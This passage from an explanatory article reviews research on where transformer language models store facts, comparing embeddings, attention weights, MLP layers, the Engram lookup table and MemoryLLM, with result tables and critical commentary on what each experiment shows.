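- **Changing one attribute.** They changed a subject's vector just enough to replace its answer for one relation. The model mostly gave the new answer to that question and kept its answers to the others.
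- **Transfer to new facts.** They froze the trained model, drew an entirely new set of random facts, and used the readout matrices to calculate new subject embeddings that contain the new answers. Without further training, the model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. The same procedure gave near-chance results for a model trained with frozen embeddings.

The transfer test is the most informative because an MLP that stored the old facts could not answer questions about the new ones. But the transfer wasn't perfect, so the MLP may have partly adapted to the original embeddings.

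The models also made different kinds of mistakes. With d = 48 and 16 relations, the trained-embedding model got 59 per cent of the answers right. In 84 per cent of its errors, it gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, such as Anna's workplace when asked for her birthplace. A frozen-embedding model with 55 per cent accuracy made this mistake in 39 per cent of its errors.

### Pretrained models and longer names

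Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained linear probes to predict the output-matrix row of the answer's first token from the residual stream at the subject. The facts were about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and they tested the probes on subjects that were not in the training set.

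Each probe's score was its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For people, the average score was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. In a second test, on facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the probes' top choice was right 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

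These results are compatible with the theory but don't show which weights supplied the attributes. The score at the input may come partly from the names themselves. The relations for people included gender, main language and country of birth, and a name like Giuseppe suggests a man who speaks Italian. We would also expect the improvement in later layers if early MLP layers add attributes at the subject's position, as the interventions on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggested.

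Names with several tokens are a more basic problem for the theory. "Michael" and "Jordan" each occur in many names, so neither embedding can specify one person's sport. Earlier layers therefore have to build a vector for the whole name before a simple selector can use it. The embedding table is also relatively small. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it has 525 million weights (128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers), while the MLP layers have 5.6 billion.

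*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of this process, in which a method translates a model's hidden states at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into text. After the first two layers, the translation describes a country in the United Kingdom. After layer 5, it describes a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales. It doesn't describe Diana and her marriage to Charles until after layer 6. Some weights in these layers must link the combination of words to the person.

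Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer model on sentences about the same entities and found that linear readout from the input embeddings was less accurate when names could span several tokens. It was right 71 per cent of the time on average with one token per word, and over 97 per cent of the time when each entity had a single token.

### Attention weights as a store

An attention head multiplies the vectors it reads by fixed matrices, and in Nichani and colleagues' analysis these matrices can store facts as a linear associative memory. This would explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP layers kept nearly the usual capacity per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact.

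Most of the facts behind that result must be in the attention weights, because the token embeddings can't explain it. The invented biographies used only 3,275 different tokens, and the people's names combined first, middle and last names from a shared stock. A model with the shape of the smallest GPT-2 and no MLP layers would have about 28 million attention weights and only 2.5 million embedding weights.

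However, this result is about capacity per parameter. MLP layers contain two-thirds of the weights in a GPT-2 block, so removing them cuts the blocks' total capacity by about two-thirds unless the model is made larger. MLP layers also seem to learn facts faster. After 100 exposures, removing them reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. Shrinking them to a quarter of their usual size had almost no effect on capacity per parameter.

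Allen-Zhu and Li also mention an experiment that they left out of the paper. When they removed the last layer of a model that was near its capacity, the model lost much more than that layer's share of its knowledge. They compare this to a combination lock that needs all its parts. But removing a layer can also disrupt how the model reads out facts stored elsewhere, so the loss doesn't show how much knowledge that layer stored.

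Evidence from existing models is harder to interpret. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that recall in Qwen models depends heavily on attention, and concludes that their early attention layers store many of the facts. But attention also combines the parts of a name, so blocking it would hurt recall even if the MLP layers stored every fact. A second test in the same paper is evidence against its conclusion. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, cutting off the attention layers with the most concentrated causal effects reduced the measured effect by 8 per cent, while doing the same to MLP layers reduced it by 84 per cent.

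Attention weights can also take in new content. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, compared updates to different matrices. Attention absorbed 117 bits per million trainable weights, and the MLP layers absorbed 118. Within the MLP layers, the gate and up-projection together absorbed 130, while the down-projection absorbed 72. These amounts are thousands of times smaller than the capacity of trained models, so they show how easily one can write to each matrix, not how much it can hold or where existing facts are.

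### Freezing attention or the MLP layers

Another way to compare the two is to freeze one at its random initial values throughout training. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) did this with small Llama-style models. The models had to memorise 262,144 random pairs, each linking a key to one of 512 values, for a total of about 2.4 million bits.

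| What the researchers froze | Accuracy | Bits per trainable parameter | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 |
| All MLP matrices | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 |
| Query and key matrices in attention | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 |
| The attention pattern itself | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 |

In the last row, each position combines the others with fixed random weights that don't depend on the text.

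Freezing the MLP layers reduced memorising capacity the most, partly because it halved the number of trainable weights. Capacity per trainable weight also fell by more than half. The model with frozen MLP layers still scored 100 per cent when it had to find a value in the prompt, compared with 11 per cent for the model with a fixed attention pattern. Trainable MLP layers thus mattered most for memorising, and attention that responds to the input mattered most for using the prompt.

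The experiment doesn't rule out attention storing facts, because the models with frozen queries and keys could still train their value matrices. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value matrix determines what the head passes on from them, so the value matrix could contain associations. Training the queries and keys as well increased the number of trainable weights by only 9 per cent but raised accuracy from 69 to 100 per cent. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP layers work together to memorise.

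A frozen MLP, unlike a missing one, still adds the output of random matrices to the residual stream, and the other weights have to compensate for it. This may partly explain why freezing the MLP layers reduced capacity so much here, while removing them had little effect in Allen-Zhu and Li's longest training runs. The tasks and amounts of training also differed.

### A lookup table for short phrases

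Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tested Engram, a large lookup table of trained vectors that sits beside the ordinary layers. At each position, Engram hashes the last two tokens and the last three tokens to select rows in the table. For "Princess of Wales", it fetches vectors for "of Wales" and for the whole phrase. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length and joins the fetched vectors into one vector e.

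The table doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so a gate checks whether e fits the context. If h is the residual stream, the gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and norm rescales a vector. Engram adds α W_V e to the residual stream, after a small further step that combines neighbouring positions. Where a phrase doesn't fit the context, α should be close to zero.

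Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on 262 billion tokens. The baseline had mixture-of-experts layers with 72 selectable experts each. In the Engram model, they reduced this to 55 and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion weights. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion weights, which made it larger in total.

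| Test | Experts only | Engram, same total size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At equal size, the table raised scores by only 0.2 and 1.9 points on the two direct tests of factual knowledge, but by 5 points on BBH. If its main effect were to store more facts, the factual tests should have improved the most. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table replaces the early layers' processing of names and set phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. In support, they found that the Engram model's residual stream after layer 5 was most similar to the baseline's after about layer 12.

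The best position for the table also fits this explanation. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2 and became less useful in deeper layers. Layer 1 was slightly worse, probably because the gate needs some context from attention before it can detect whether a phrase fits.

A table can't replace the experts altogether. Prediction error was lowest when the table got 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. With about 60 per cent in the table, the model was no better than one with experts only, and beyond that it got worse.

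These results suggest that ordinary transformers use early layers for work that a table could do with less compute. But the phrases in the table include idioms and grammatical patterns as well as names, and the 55 remaining experts could still store facts. An improvement after adding a table also doesn't show where the baseline stored the same information.

### MLP layers that see only the current token

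*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, cuts every MLP layer off from the context by giving it the current token's input embedding instead of the residual stream. Each layer's output for a token is therefore the same wherever the token occurs, so it can be computed in advance for the whole vocabulary and stored in a table. STEM replaced only the up-projection with a table, and its gate still depends on the context.

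Jaiswal and colleagues halved the outputs of these layers in a trained model with about a billion parameters to find out what the layers contribute. They expected this to hurt recall more than reasoning. The table shows five of their eight tests, with the score expected from guessing for each.

| Test | Their category | Full strength | Half strength | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | recall | 36.1 | 10.9 | about 0 |
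| ARC-Easy | recall | 51.6 | 31.7 | 25 |
| HellaSwag | reasoning | 37.2 | 33.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | reasoning | 70.2 | 68.0 | 50 |
| WinoGrande | reasoning | 52.3 | 50.1 | 50 |

Scores fell further on the tests classed as recall, but that classification is doubtful. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which readers can usually work out from the rest, so it hardly tests stored facts. The model was close to guessing on WinoGrande from the start, so its score there had little room to fall. The best evidence is that the model lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on the science questions in ARC-Easy, but only about a tenth on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

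Removing the context from the MLP layers also made the models much worse for their size. With 737 million parameters in total, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. An ordinary model with only 265 million parameters reached 23.2. This suggests that much of what ordinary MLP layers compute depends on combinations of the token and its context.

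Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by moving three-eighths of the MLP weights into a linear layer that reads the residual stream and keeping the other five-eighths as memory for single tokens. At about a billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens, this version came close to the ordinary model's perplexity. More than half of the MLP weights can therefore operate without context, with little increase in perplexity, if the model is trained that way from the start.
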